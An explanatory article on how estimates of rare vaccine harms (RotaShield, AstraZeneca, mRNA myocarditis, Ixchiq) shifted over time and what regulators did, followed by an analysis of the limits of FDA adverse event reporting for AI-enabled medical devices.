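The first estimate of a rare harm is based on a few cases among the first people to use a product. By the second estimate, other kinds of people have used the product and doctors have learned what to look for. The histories of four vaccines show how much estimates can change, and what regulators did before the estimates settled.

### RotaShield and bowel obstruction

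In August 1998, the FDA approved RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, compared with 1 of about 4,600 who received a placebo. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the label listed intussusception as a possible side effect.

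By early July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception after the vaccine. In 12 of them the infant fell ill within a week of a dose. The CDC estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses, and in New York State about 51 of every 100,000 infants went into hospital with the condition each year. A harmless vaccine should therefore have been followed, within a week, by about

1.5 million × 51/100,000 × 7/365 ≈ 15 cases

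There were fewer reports than expected cases, but the CDC was still worried. It knew that VAERS missed many cases, 13 of the 15 infants had fallen ill after their first dose, and early results from health records in California and Minnesota suggested more cases than expected. On July 16 it advised doctors to stop using RotaShield until November while it investigated. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

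Better estimates came in 2001. Murphy and colleagues, in the New England Journal of Medicine, compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. The odds of the illness were about 22 times higher than normal between 3 and 14 days after the first dose, from which they estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. Kramarz and colleagues estimated one in 11,073 in a cohort study using the records of ten US health organisations. Experts later settled on about one in 10,000, or 100 per million infants, compared with 8 per million doses in the reports of July 1999.

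### The AstraZeneca vaccine and clots with low platelets

In March 2021 Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) replied that it knew of 30 clotting events among nearly 5 million vaccinated people, a rate no higher than in the general population. This was true, but the count covered clots of every kind. Ordinary clots are so common that a few cases of an unusual disorder did not noticeably raise the total.

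The unusual patients had clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and few platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. A week later the EMA looked separately at people under 50. It had 12 reports of clots in the brain's veins within 14 days of vaccination, compared with an expected 1.35. The UK regulator, the MHRA, knew of only 5 cases of such clots with low platelets after 11 million doses, or about 0.5 per million.

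By the end of March the UK had 79 cases after 20.2 million doses, or about 4 per million. At the earlier rate, the additional doses would have raised the total only from 5 to 9. Part of the increase came from widening the definition to include clots outside the brain, which accounted for 35 of the 79 cases. But brain clots alone rose from 5 to 44 in two weeks. Doctors now knew what to look for, including in patients they had already treated, and people vaccinated in early March had had time to fall ill.

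Norway's rate was much higher than the UK's from the start. Schultz and colleagues (2021) described five cases among roughly 130,000 recipients, or 38 per million. Norway had given the vaccine mainly to health workers of working age, while the UK had begun with the very old. Pavord and colleagues (2021) later confirmed with UK data that the risk was higher in younger people. They identified 220 definite or probable cases and estimated a risk of at least 1 in 50,000 for people under 50 and about 1 in 100,000 for older people.

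Governments changed their policies soon after the estimates changed. On April 7, the UK advised offering people under 30 an alternative to the vaccine, and a month later it extended the advice to those under 40. Germany and France limited the vaccine to older adults, and Denmark stopped using it.

### mRNA vaccines and myocarditis

Israel began vaccinating early, and its health ministry asked hospitals to report every case of myocarditis. In June 2021, the risk estimated from these reports was between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000 for men aged 16 to 24. The estimate was lower after specialists had reviewed the records. Mevorach and colleagues (2021) put the risk in the 30 days after the second Pfizer dose at 1 in 6,637, even for males aged 16 to 19, the group with the highest risk.

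Passive reports in the US gave lower rates. *Risk of Myocarditis and Pericarditis among Young Adults following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccinations* (Alami, Krewski and colleagues, 2022) used VAERS reports up to July 9, 2021. It found 205 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis within seven days of 3.1 million second Pfizer doses in males aged 12 to 17. This is 66 per million doses, compared with a background rate of at most 2.4 per million. The study had to exclude the 20% of reports that lacked a dose number. If those reports resembled the others, including them would raise the rate to about 83 per million.

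Oster and colleagues (2022) used VAERS data through August and narrower age bands. They found 106 cases of myocarditis alone per million second Pfizer doses in boys aged 16 and 17, and 71 per million in boys aged 12 to 15.

US insurance claims suggested that the true rates were higher than those in VAERS. Wong and colleagues (2022) found 1.71 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis per 100,000 men aged 18 to 25 per day in the week after a second Pfizer dose, and 2.17 after Moderna, or about 120 and 150 per million over the seven days. In VAERS, the rate for men aged 18 to 24 after the second Pfizer dose was 52 per million. Under-reporting probably explains some of the gap, but the insurance study also included pericarditis and relied on diagnosis codes that nobody had checked against medical records.

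These sources' estimates for young men differ by a factor of two or three, but averaging over everyone changes the rate much more. Across all ages, both sexes and both doses, Alami and colleagues found 1,417 cases after 318.5 million doses, or 4.4 per million. The rate for teenage boys after the second dose was 15 times as high. *Machine learning-assisted mRNA vaccine pharmacovigilance* (He, Mao and Wang, 2026) cites an Israeli study by Witberg and colleagues that found 2.13 cases per 100,000 people overall and about 10.7 per 100,000 among males aged 16 to 29.

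Some countries went further than the FDA's June 2021 warning. That October, Sweden stopped giving the Moderna vaccine to people under 30, and Finland stopped giving it to men under 30. In February 2022, the CDC advised that an eight-week gap between doses might be best for some people, especially young men.

### Ixchiq and serious illness in older people

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and severe joint pain. It contains a live, weakened form of the virus. In the main trial, 3,082 people received it, but only 346 of them were 65 or older. The FDA licensed it for adults in November 2023.

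Hills, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance for adverse events following use of live attenuated chikungunya vaccine*, reviewed the US reports for 2024. Six were serious, and all six patients were men of 65 or older who fell ill three to five days after vaccination. Three had encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function. A data company estimated sales at 13,891 doses, and 52.7% of the doses given in retail pharmacies went to people in that age group. The rate was therefore

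6 ÷ (13,891 × 0.527) ≈ 82 per 100,000 doses

The 95% interval runs from 30 to 180. The sales data covered only about 90% of doses, so the rate may have been closer to 74.

In April 2025 the CDC's vaccine advisers voted to make being 65 or older a reason for caution with the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq. Ten days later France withdrew its recommendation for older people on Réunion, where it was using the vaccine against a large outbreak. By May 7 the EMA had counted 17 serious events worldwide, two of them fatal, and it recommended a pause for people aged 65 and over. Two days later US agencies recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over. In July the EMA's safety committee decided to lift its restriction after reviewing 28 serious cases and three deaths. EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025) explains that older people are also at higher risk from chikungunya, so they may benefit most when the chance of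 infection is significant. The FDA lifted the US pause on August 6 and approved a label with stronger warnings.

Sixteen days after its August 6 decision, the FDA suspended the licence. In its suspension letter, FDA (2025) counted 32 serious reports worldwide, including 21 hospitalisations and three deaths. The August 6 decision had used data up to July 16, and the agency had since learned of four more serious events. Four reports were too few to change the estimated rate much, but one patient was a 55-year-old man with no known illness except high blood pressure, which suggested that an age limit might not be enough. The agency also had laboratory evidence, with positive tests for the vaccine strain of the virus in one death and four serious reports.

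*Post-licensure Safety of the Live-Attenuated Chikungunya Vaccine in Older Adults* (De Sá, Machado and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide total at 35 serious events after about 55,900 doses by the end of August 2025. People aged 65 and over received 33% of the doses and had 77% of the events, a reporting rate of 146 per 100,000 doses, compared with 21 for younger people. The ratio is about 7, with an interval from 3 to 17.5. The underlying figures come from a summary by researchers affiliated with the manufacturer, and nobody knows whether doctors report events equally often for both age groups.

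The trial was too small to settle the question. De Sá and colleagues calculate that, at the US rate, there was about a 25% chance that at least one of its 346 older participants would have such an event. One did, a 66-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat and low sodium, but a single case could not reveal a pattern.

The vaccine has since lost its licence in the US and the UK. Valneva (2026), the manufacturer, announced in January that it was withdrawing its US applications, and the FDA revoked the licence ten days later. In the UK, the MHRA paused the vaccine's use in older people, made restrictions permanent in February 2026, and withdrew the authorisation in October, according to advice from the country's vaccination committee (JCVI's *Chikungunya vaccine in UK travellers*). Valneva said that the UK withdrawal followed a review of existing data, not a new safety problem, and that its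 licences in the European Union, Canada and Brazil were unchanged (Asianet Newsable's *VALN Stock Plunges 7% After-Hours As UK Revokes Valneva’s IXCHIQ Authorization*). In June, the EMA's medicines committee had recommended limiting the vaccine to people aged 12 and over at high risk of infection (EMA's *Ixchiq* (2026)). Brazil limits it to ages 18 to 59.

### The main estimates side by side

All rates in this table are per million doses or people. Where a study published a rate for the group but no count, the table shows that rate.

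| Vaccine and date | Cases | Exposure | Group | Risk window | Rate per million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, July 1999 | 12 reports | 1.5 million doses | Infants | 1 week | 8 | CDC, from VAERS |
| RotaShield, 2001 | 1 extra case | 4,670–9,474 infants | Infants | Highest risk 3–14 days after dose 1 | 106–214 | Murphy and colleagues |
| RotaShield, 2001 | 1 extra case | 11,073 infants | Infants | Highest risk 3–7 days after dose 1 | 90 | Kramarz and colleagues |
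| AstraZeneca, mid-March 2021 | 30 clots of any kind | About 5 million people | All recipients | None fixed | 6 | EMA |
| AstraZeneca, mid-March 2021 | 5 brain clots with low platelets | 11 million doses | UK recipients | None fixed | 0.5 | MHRA |
| AstraZeneca, end of March 2021 | 79 clots with low platelets | 20.2 million doses | UK recipients | None fixed | 4 | MHRA |
| AstraZeneca, April 2021 | 5 | About 130,000 people | Mostly health workers, Norway | 10 days | 38 | Schultz and colleagues |
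| AstraZeneca, August 2021 | 1 | 50,000 people | Under 50, UK | 5–30 days | At least 20 | Pavord and colleagues |
| AstraZeneca, August 2021 | 1 | 100,000 people | 50 and over, UK | 5–30 days | 10 | Pavord and colleagues |
| Pfizer, July 2021 | 205 | 3.1 million second doses | Males 12–17, US | 7 days | 66 | Alami and colleagues |
| Pfizer, late 2021 | 1 | 6,637 people | Males 16–19, Israel | 30 days after dose 2 | 151 | Mevorach and colleagues |
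| Pfizer, 2022 | 1.71 | 100,000 person-days | Men 18–25, US | 7 days after dose 2 | 120 | Wong and colleagues |
| Ixchiq, 2024 | 6 | About 7,300 doses | 65 and over, US | None fixed | 820 | Hills and colleagues |
| Ixchiq, August 2025 | About 27 | About 18,400 doses | 65 and over, worldwide | None fixed | 1,460 | De Sá and colleagues |
| Ixchiq, August 2025 | About 8 | About 37,500 doses | Under 65, worldwide | None fixed | 210 | De Sá and colleagues |

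### Why the numbers moved

The overall rate of harm can rise as the mix of recipients changes, even if nobody's risk has changed. Suppose a vaccine causes a disorder in 5 of every million older recipients and 20 of every million younger ones (invented numbers). If the rollout starts with older people, the overall rate starts at 5 per million and rises as younger people are vaccinated.

| | Older recipients | Younger recipients | Overall rate |
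|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the rollout | 10 million, 50 cases | 1 million, 20 cases | 70 in 11 million = 6.4 per million |
| Later | 10 million, 50 cases | 10 million, 200 cases | 250 in 20 million = 12.5 per million |

If the age mix of users changes after rollout, a newspaper could report that the risk had nearly doubled even though each person's risk hadn't changed. Publishing rates by age from the start avoids this problem, provided each group has enough cases. Different age mixes also explain how Norway and the UK could report such different figures for the AstraZeneca vaccine, though Norwegian doctors may also have been quicker to recognise cases.

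Recognition affected the AstraZeneca figures more than the others because the disorder had no name in early March 2021. If a patient had a clot in the brain and a low platelet count, these looked like two separate problems, and hospitals might record only one. In April, researchers in several countries found that most patients had antibodies against a protein called platelet factor 4. Doctors could then use a blood test to confirm or rule out cases.

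Changing the definition or the risk window changes the count even if doctors find the same patients. The Israeli rate for teenage boys covers 30 days, while the VAERS rate covers 7. Since most cases of myocarditis after these vaccines began within a week, the longer window adds mainly background cases, which are few among teenagers.

Late reports almost always push an early estimate upward. Suppose a different million people receive a vaccine on the first day of each week for four weeks, and 10 in every million fall ill ten days later. Each report takes another 14 days to arrive. By the end of the fourth week, the regulator has reports only from the first million people, so it divides 10 reports by 4 million doses and gets 2.5 per million. A month later, the four million doses will have produced 40 reports, or 10 per million. Analysts can avoid this underestimate by counting only doses given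 long enough ago for the cases to have occurred and reached the database.

Stimulated reporting can also raise the count. VAERS had 15 reports about RotaShield when the CDC called for a pause, and about 100 confirmed cases by the end of 1999, although hardly any infants had received the vaccine since July. With COVID-19 vaccines, public interest was high from the start, and Morris notes that Google searches for "VAERS" rose nearly 100-fold after the rollout began.

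The denominator can be wrong by more than the numerator. In *A Pharmacoepidemiological Study of Myocarditis and Pericarditis Following the First Dose*, Tome, Cowan and Fung (2023) divided European reports by the 484 million people who had supposedly received a first Pfizer dose, but the countries concerned have only about 450 million people. The numerator is also flawed, because the reports rarely gave the dose number and the study counted every case as following the first dose. For pericarditis, the ratio of observed to expected cases was 7.5 with the lowest background rate considered and 0.75 with the highest. If the true number of recipients were 300 million (an invented figure), the lower ratio would rise to 1.2, and the apparent protective effect would disappear.

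On Réunion, the estimated rate of severe reactions to the Ixchiq vaccine depends on whether it is calculated from doses deployed or people vaccinated. *Chikungunya Vaccines in Travel Medicine* describes about 40,000 doses "deployed" on the island, but De Sá and colleagues cite 6,418 adults vaccinated there and a series of five severe reactions. Five cases are 78 per 100,000 people vaccinated but only 12.5 per 100,000 doses deployed. The case and dose counts must also cover the same period. The EMA's July 2025 announcement gives 28 serious cases and about 36,000 doses, but those doses were used by early May, when the EMA knew of 17 cases. Dividing 28 by 36,000 gives 78 per 100,000, while dividing 17 by 36,000 gives 47.

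Sometimes the risk changes because people use the product differently. In Ontario, myocarditis was less common among people who waited at least eight weeks between mRNA vaccine doses than among those who waited 30 days or less. A country that lengthened the interval could therefore expect its rate to fall, though the earlier estimate would still be correct for the old schedule. If the manufacturer changes the product, the old and new versions also need separate rates, which is possible only if the reports identify the version.

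Chance also affects estimates based on few cases. The Ixchiq rate for older people rose from 82 to 146 per 100,000, but the interval around the first estimate already extended to 180. The second figure is worldwide and includes frail people in their eighties on Réunion, so a real difference between the groups is also plausible. With only six cases in the first estimate, nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to chance and how much to that difference.

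### Estimates that fell, and a signal that faded

Estimates from passive reports tend to start too low, as the AstraZeneca figures did. But when someone has already spotted a cluster and gone looking for more cases, the first estimate is often too high, because a cluster that is unusually large by chance is more likely to attract attention. The Israeli estimate for young men fell, either for a reason like this or because the reviewers rejected doubtful diagnoses. The RotaShield estimates also fell slightly, from Murphy and colleagues' range to the one in 10,000 that experts adopted.

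Other signals weaken as more data arrive. In January 2023 the CDC and the FDA announced a possible excess of strokes among people aged 65 and over after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster, but did not change their advice. The signal came from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, where about 130 of some 550,000 recipients had a stroke in the first three weeks, roughly 1.5 times the rate in the following three weeks. Medicare and veterans' records did not show the same increase, and the excess in the Datalink shrank as data accumulated. A later Medicare study did find a slightly raised stroke risk in some groups who had received a flu vaccine on the same day, so the question remained partly open.

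### What a regulator should do in the meantime

A regulator that sees a new safety signal has to decide whether to pause a rollout before it knows the rate of harm. The argument for pausing early is that a dose can't be undone but can usually be delayed a few weeks. If doctors give a million doses a week and the risk turns out to be 20 serious cases per million doses, each week of waiting for better data without pausing leads to about 20 serious cases.

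A pause can also improve the estimate quickly. Ten days after US agencies paused the Janssen vaccine, the number of known cases of clots with low platelets had risen from six to 15, all in women, and the agencies could estimate a rate of about 7 per million for women under 50. Doctors had meanwhile learned not to give these patients heparin, the usual treatment for clots, because it might make them worse. An announcement alone might have achieved the same, but fewer people would have noticed it.

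The case against starts from the disease. A delay of three weeks during an epidemic leaves people unprotected when they are most likely to be infected. Researchers at Cambridge's Winton Centre set the two risks side by side for the AstraZeneca vaccine in April 2021. These are their figures per 100,000 people, assuming 16 weeks with little virus in circulation:

| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented | Serious clotting cases caused |
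|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

For people in their sixties, the clotting risk would have had to be 70 times the estimate for the harm to equal the benefit, so no plausible revision would have made a pause worthwhile. For people in their twenties, the vaccine was already a poor choice, at least when infections were rare and other vaccines were available. The decision was hardest for people in their thirties. If their risk was nearer the 2 per 100,000 that Pavord and colleagues later estimated for everyone under 50, most of the margin between benefit and harm was gone, and the UK did change its advice for them in May. A pause for all ages, which several European countries imposed in March, was hard to justify on these numbers, though officials did not have them yet.

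Pauses may also damage confidence. In YouGov polls after the March suspensions, 61% of people in France and 55% in Germany considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe. We can't tell from the polls how much of this was due to the pauses and how much to the news about clots. Regulators who had let vaccination continue without comment might have lost more trust when the 79 British cases were made public.

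What happened after RotaShield is the strongest evidence that a pause can do harm. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 and with about 4 million births a year, full use of the vaccine in the US would have caused about 400 cases of intussusception annually. Rotavirus put more than 50,000 American children in hospital each year but killed only a few dozen, so Americans could do without the vaccine. In poorer countries, rotavirus killed about 1 child in 300. Even if every case of intussusception there had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved far more children than it killed, so long as it prevented more than a few percent of rotavirus deaths. But health ministries were reluctant to use a product that the US had abandoned, and the next rotavirus vaccines did not reach the market until the mid-2000s. Their makers had to run trials with more than 60,000 infants each to look for the same harm.

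Suspending Ixchiq did little harm to US travellers, because few are likely to catch chikungunya and they can choose Vimkunya, a vaccine with no live virus. The evidence that Vimkunya is safe for older people is still weak. De Sá and colleagues cite a report by its manufacturer's employees of more than 12,500 doses without a serious event in anyone aged 65 or over, but the report doesn't give the number of recipients that old. For a 70-year-old on Réunion during the outbreak, Ixchiq's serious-event rate of 1 or 2 per 1,000 has to be weighed against a substantial chance of infection, so a European regulator could reasonably reach a different decision from the same data.

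A regulator can act without a precise rate, but it needs to know whether its decision would change anywhere within the plausible range. If the benefit is clear even at the upper limit, it can warn doctors and continue the rollout. A pause makes sense for groups in which the range includes net harm, preferably with a date for the next decision and a list of the data that would settle it. The European pause for Ixchiq was roughly like this. It applied to one age group and lasted about two months, while a committee reviewed the cases.

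Safety data are easily lost when a product is withdrawn. The FDA had required Valneva to run a randomised trial with at least 10,000 vaccinated people, partly to measure severe chikungunya-like reactions. FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026) records that the agency revoked the licence at the company's request and released the company from that obligation. A better estimate may now come from Brazil, where a campaign vaccinated nearly 80,000 adults between February and October 2026 (RTTNews' *Valneva Reports Five-Year Antibody Persistence For Chikungunya Vaccine IXCHIQ* (2026)). The campaign's safety results are not out yet, but at the worldwide reporting rate for people under 65, that many doses should produce about 17 serious reports.

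## How well does adverse event reporting work for medical devices that use AI?

The FDA has authorised just over 1,500 medical devices that use AI, according to *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a page by the consultancy Hardian Health. Most help doctors read scans, while others monitor heart rhythms, identify bacteria or guide surgeons. Reports of injuries and malfunctions go to MAUDE, the FDA's database for medical devices. These reports can reveal a failure that somebody notices, such as a monitor that doesn't send an alarm, but they are much less useful when the device gives a wrong answer that looks plausible.

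### What the reports contain

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe their study, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, as the first systematic assessment of adverse event reports for AI devices. The FDA had authorised about 950 such devices by August 2024. The researchers studied 823 that it had cleared between 2010 and 2023, and found 943 reports about them. Manufacturers and others had classified 91% of these reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports about devices without AI.

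Two products accounted for 63% of the reports. One is a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms in patient samples (319 reports, mostly of misidentified microbes). The other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275 reports, mainly of incorrect readings). The paper also states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but its table gives 82% for the four most-reported product types. Either way, a few products account for most of the reports. These products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Their manufacturers may report more diligently, and nobody knows how often people used each device.

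Many reports lack basic information:

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be an error, since the paper lists 610 empty fields among the 943 reports, which is 65%. The missing locations are a particular problem for AI because a tool may work well in the hospitals that supplied its training data but badly in one with different scanners or older patients. Without locations, an analyst could not tell whether ten reports came from the same hospital.

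The outcome categories can also mislead. Both reports classified as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and in both cases the family's information gave no reason to blame the device. One report classified as an injury concerned a patient who had a negative result from software that assesses blood flow to the heart, then developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer traced the wrong result to a human analyst. Several malfunction reports about the glucose monitor describe user mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

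### Can a report show that the AI was at fault?

Babic and colleagues point out that a report of a patient's death rarely has enough detail to show whether the patient died because of the device, because of the AI inside it, or merely while using it. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and found that 108 (25%) described an event to which the AI had potentially contributed. Another 148 (34%) had too little information for reviewers to tell. The share of events to which the AI potentially contributed could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%, depending on how many of those 148 involved the AI.

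Reviewers also have to decide whether to count human mistakes. Excluding them would isolate software faults, but Babic and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors in using AI devices were especially likely to cause harm. A tool that shows a patient's risk in a form doctors regularly misread is dangerous even if every calculation is correct.

More complete forms would solve only part of this. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. This isn't evidence of a malfunction, because even if the device's estimates were perfectly accurate, one in five patients given an 80% chance would not have the disease. But if the device gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, because chance would almost never produce a number so far below the expected 80. Finding this fault requires comparing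 predictions with outcomes for the whole group, and no individual report can contain that comparison.

Babic and colleagues conclude that a reporting system built around single events is unsuited to many of the problems AI causes. A tool may become less accurate because the patients change, or because the relationship between symptoms and disease changes. It may also make more errors for one ethnic group than another, or treat two nearly identical patients differently. None of these is an adverse event under the current rules unless it leads to a reportable injury or malfunction. Doctors are also unlikely to report a triage tool that is so unhelpful they ignore it.

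This is a strong argument against relying on reports alone, but they are still worth collecting. A remote heart monitoring platform in the same data had only two reports, both of alerts that failed to reach the right people. Nobody suffered severe harm, but the next missed alert could be fatal, so two clear reports like these can be enough to justify a repair.

### Recalled devices with no reports

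Recalls are a rough check on adverse event reports, because a manufacturer that corrects or withdraws a device has accepted that something is wrong with it. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) linked 691 AI devices to the FDA's records of adverse events and recalls. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did the same for a longer list of devices and added safety notices from 18 European countries.

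| | Lin and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 691 | 903 |
| Devices with at least one report in MAUDE | 36 (5.2%) | 52 (5.8%) |
| Recalled devices | 40 (5.8%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Recalled devices with no report in MAUDE | 26 of 40 (65%) | 29 of 43 (67%) |

About two-thirds of the recalled devices had no matching report. The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because both drew their devices from the FDA's list and overlap heavily. A missing report also doesn't always mean the system failed. Manufacturers sometimes find a fault in their own tests before it affects a patient, and a few recalls in Lin and colleagues' list concern paperwork or missing precautions on the label. But others involved flipped images, wrong radiation doses or scans from the wrong patient, which users could have noticed.

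The reports still have some value as a warning. Lin and colleagues found that 39% of the devices with adverse event reports were recalled, compared with 4% of those without. Wide use can also lead to both reports and recalls, because it gives users and manufacturers more chances to discover a fault.

Matching reports to AI devices is unreliable. The FDA identifies these devices by hand and has no separate code for them, as Chen, Teng and colleagues note in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports and Babic and colleagues found 943, even though Lin's team searched the database up to a later date. The teams' different device lists and matching methods probably explain most of the gap.

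Researchers also reach different conclusions about how AI devices compare with others. Lin and colleagues consider the recall rate for AI devices lower than for other devices cleared by the same route, such as surgical and implantable ones. An August 2025 study of 950 AI devices, summarised by MedTech Dive, linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The researchers say this share of early recalls is about twice that for all devices under similar rules. Both claims could be true, because the share of devices ever recalled is a different measure from how soon recalls happen. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

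### Why a low count is weak evidence of safety

A cracked probe handle is obvious to whoever picks it up, but a doctor who trusts a software tool may never learn that it missed a tumour. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of the software-only devices. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports under product codes for stand-alone software between 2015 and 2019, when MAUDE received 5.1 million reports in total. Software may cause fewer injuries, and it made up a small part of the market, but the same figures would also arise if its errors were harder to notice.

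Whether a device has any adverse event reports also depends on how long it has been on the market. In Lin and colleagues' data, 7.1% of the devices cleared before 2021 had reports, compared with 2.0% of those cleared later, which had had less time to accumulate them.

The rule of three shows how little an absence of reports can prove. With complete reporting, no reports after n uses would put the upper limit on the risk at 3/n. If only a share c of the cases reaches the database, the limit becomes

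3 ÷ (n × c)

Suppose a hospital network has used a tool on 20,000 scans and nobody has reported a harmful error. If reporting were complete, the risk would be at most 1 in about 6,700. If people report only 2% of such errors, the limit rises to 3/(20,000 × 0.02), or about 1 in 133, so there could have been about 150 harmful errors. These numbers are invented. For most AI devices, neither the number of uses nor the completeness of reporting is public.

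For nearly all AI devices cleared by the FDA, no trial has measured a rate of harm that could be compared with the adverse event reports. Lunde (2026) searched for studies of all 1,357 such devices cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

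### TruDi, before and after AI

A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the software. The FDA had received eight reports about the device in its first three years or so on the market, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026). Since the change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

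The reports from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 patients. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Reuters describes a leak of fluid from around one patient's brain, a puncture in the base of another's skull, and two strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them claims the product was "arguably safer" before the change. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that there was no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and the cases were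 still open.

The reports rose from about 2.7 a year to about 25 a year, assuming the later period lasted four years. Chance can't explain a ninefold increase with these counts. Reports of injuries rose from one in three years to at least ten in four years, which is compatible with almost no increase in the underlying rate or with an increase of several hundredfold.

But neither comparison takes account of how often surgeons used the system. In the following table, the numbers of operations are invented:

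| | Reports | Operations | Reports per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 20,000 | 0.4 |
| After AI, if use doubled | 100 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| After AI, if use grew 12.5-fold | 100 | 250,000 | 0.4 |

If use doubled, the reporting rate rose more than sixfold. If it grew 12.5-fold, the rate didn't change at all. A fair comparison would require at least this information:

| Information | Why it matters |
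|---|---|
| Operations performed with each software version | This is the exposure before and after the change |
| Other changes to the software, sensors or instructions | Any of them could have caused the errors |
| Types of operation and surgeons' experience with the system | Harder operations or new users could raise the injury rate |
| Similar injuries in operations without TruDi | Sinus surgery has some risk of injury with any equipment |
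| The share of events that people reported in each period | Publicity or lawsuits may have stimulated reporting |
| Reports that describe the same operation | Duplicates would inflate the count |
| Logs of what the system calculated and displayed | They could show whether the AI affected the position on the screen |

The logs would be especially useful here. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, which may depend on other parts of the system.

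The Reuters article came out after the reports, so it can't have prompted them, but the lawsuits or general interest in AI may have. Both lawsuits concern operations by the same surgeon, so they provide little evidence of how often other surgeons had the problem. The increase deserves investigation, but neither it nor the company's reply is enough to establish whether the device was safe or whether the AI made it more dangerous.

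### Many events in one report

Summary reports make the count even less reliable. The study mentioned earlier by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues (The BMJ, October 2026) covers all 6,308 summary reports that MAUDE received between July 2019 and June 2025. Those reports covered 159,503 events, so an analyst who counted each report as one event would understate the total by a factor of 25.

MAUDE has a field for the number of events, but manufacturers sometimes fill it in wrongly. According to HealthDay, they entered "1" on 423 summary reports, which undercounted events by 11,902, an average of 28 per report. On 694 summary reports, they stated that the report was not a summary. In 57% of the reports, the description identified no problem with the device or its use. 55% missed the deadline, which is 30 days after the manufacturer learns of the event.

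For decades the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual adverse event reports. It ended that programme in 2019, citing transparency, but kept allowing summaries through exemptions it never made public, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), an article for a consortium of investigative journalists. The number of summary reports rose from 808 in 2020 to 1,757 in 2024. The FDA has since put the reports from the old programme online, on its *MDR Data Files* page.

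These figures don't apply directly to AI devices, because 91% of the events in the study involved devices in the highest risk class, whereas all 691 AI devices that Lin and colleagues examined were in the middle class. But many AI devices are also eligible for grouped reporting. Ren and colleagues list 552 of their 903 devices as eligible for a scheme that lets manufacturers report certain malfunctions in summary form.

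Late reports are common for devices of all kinds. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis in which more than 1.2 million reports missed the legal deadline. Over 400,000 of those arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Half of the recalls that Ren and colleagues studied came within 458 days of the device's authorisation, and a six-month delay would take up about 40% of that time. The manufacturer may also have updated the software before a late report arrives, in which case the report would describe a version that nobody uses any more.

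### Missed diagnoses that nobody reports

Suppose an AI tool reads the cancer screening scans of 100,000 people, 600 of whom have cancer. The tool used to detect 90% of cancers, but it detects 85% after the clinics replace their scanners. These numbers are invented.

| | Old scanners | New scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 540 | 510 |
| Cancers missed | 60 | 90 |

Thirty more patients are wrongly reassured, and their treatment starts late. Each missed cancer looks like an ordinary miss. Patients learn of the miss months or years later, often from another doctor. If that doctor looks up the earlier scan, she has no reason to suspect a new fault, because she knows the tool has always missed one cancer in ten. Nobody can tell which 30 of the 90 patients would have had the right result with the old scanners.

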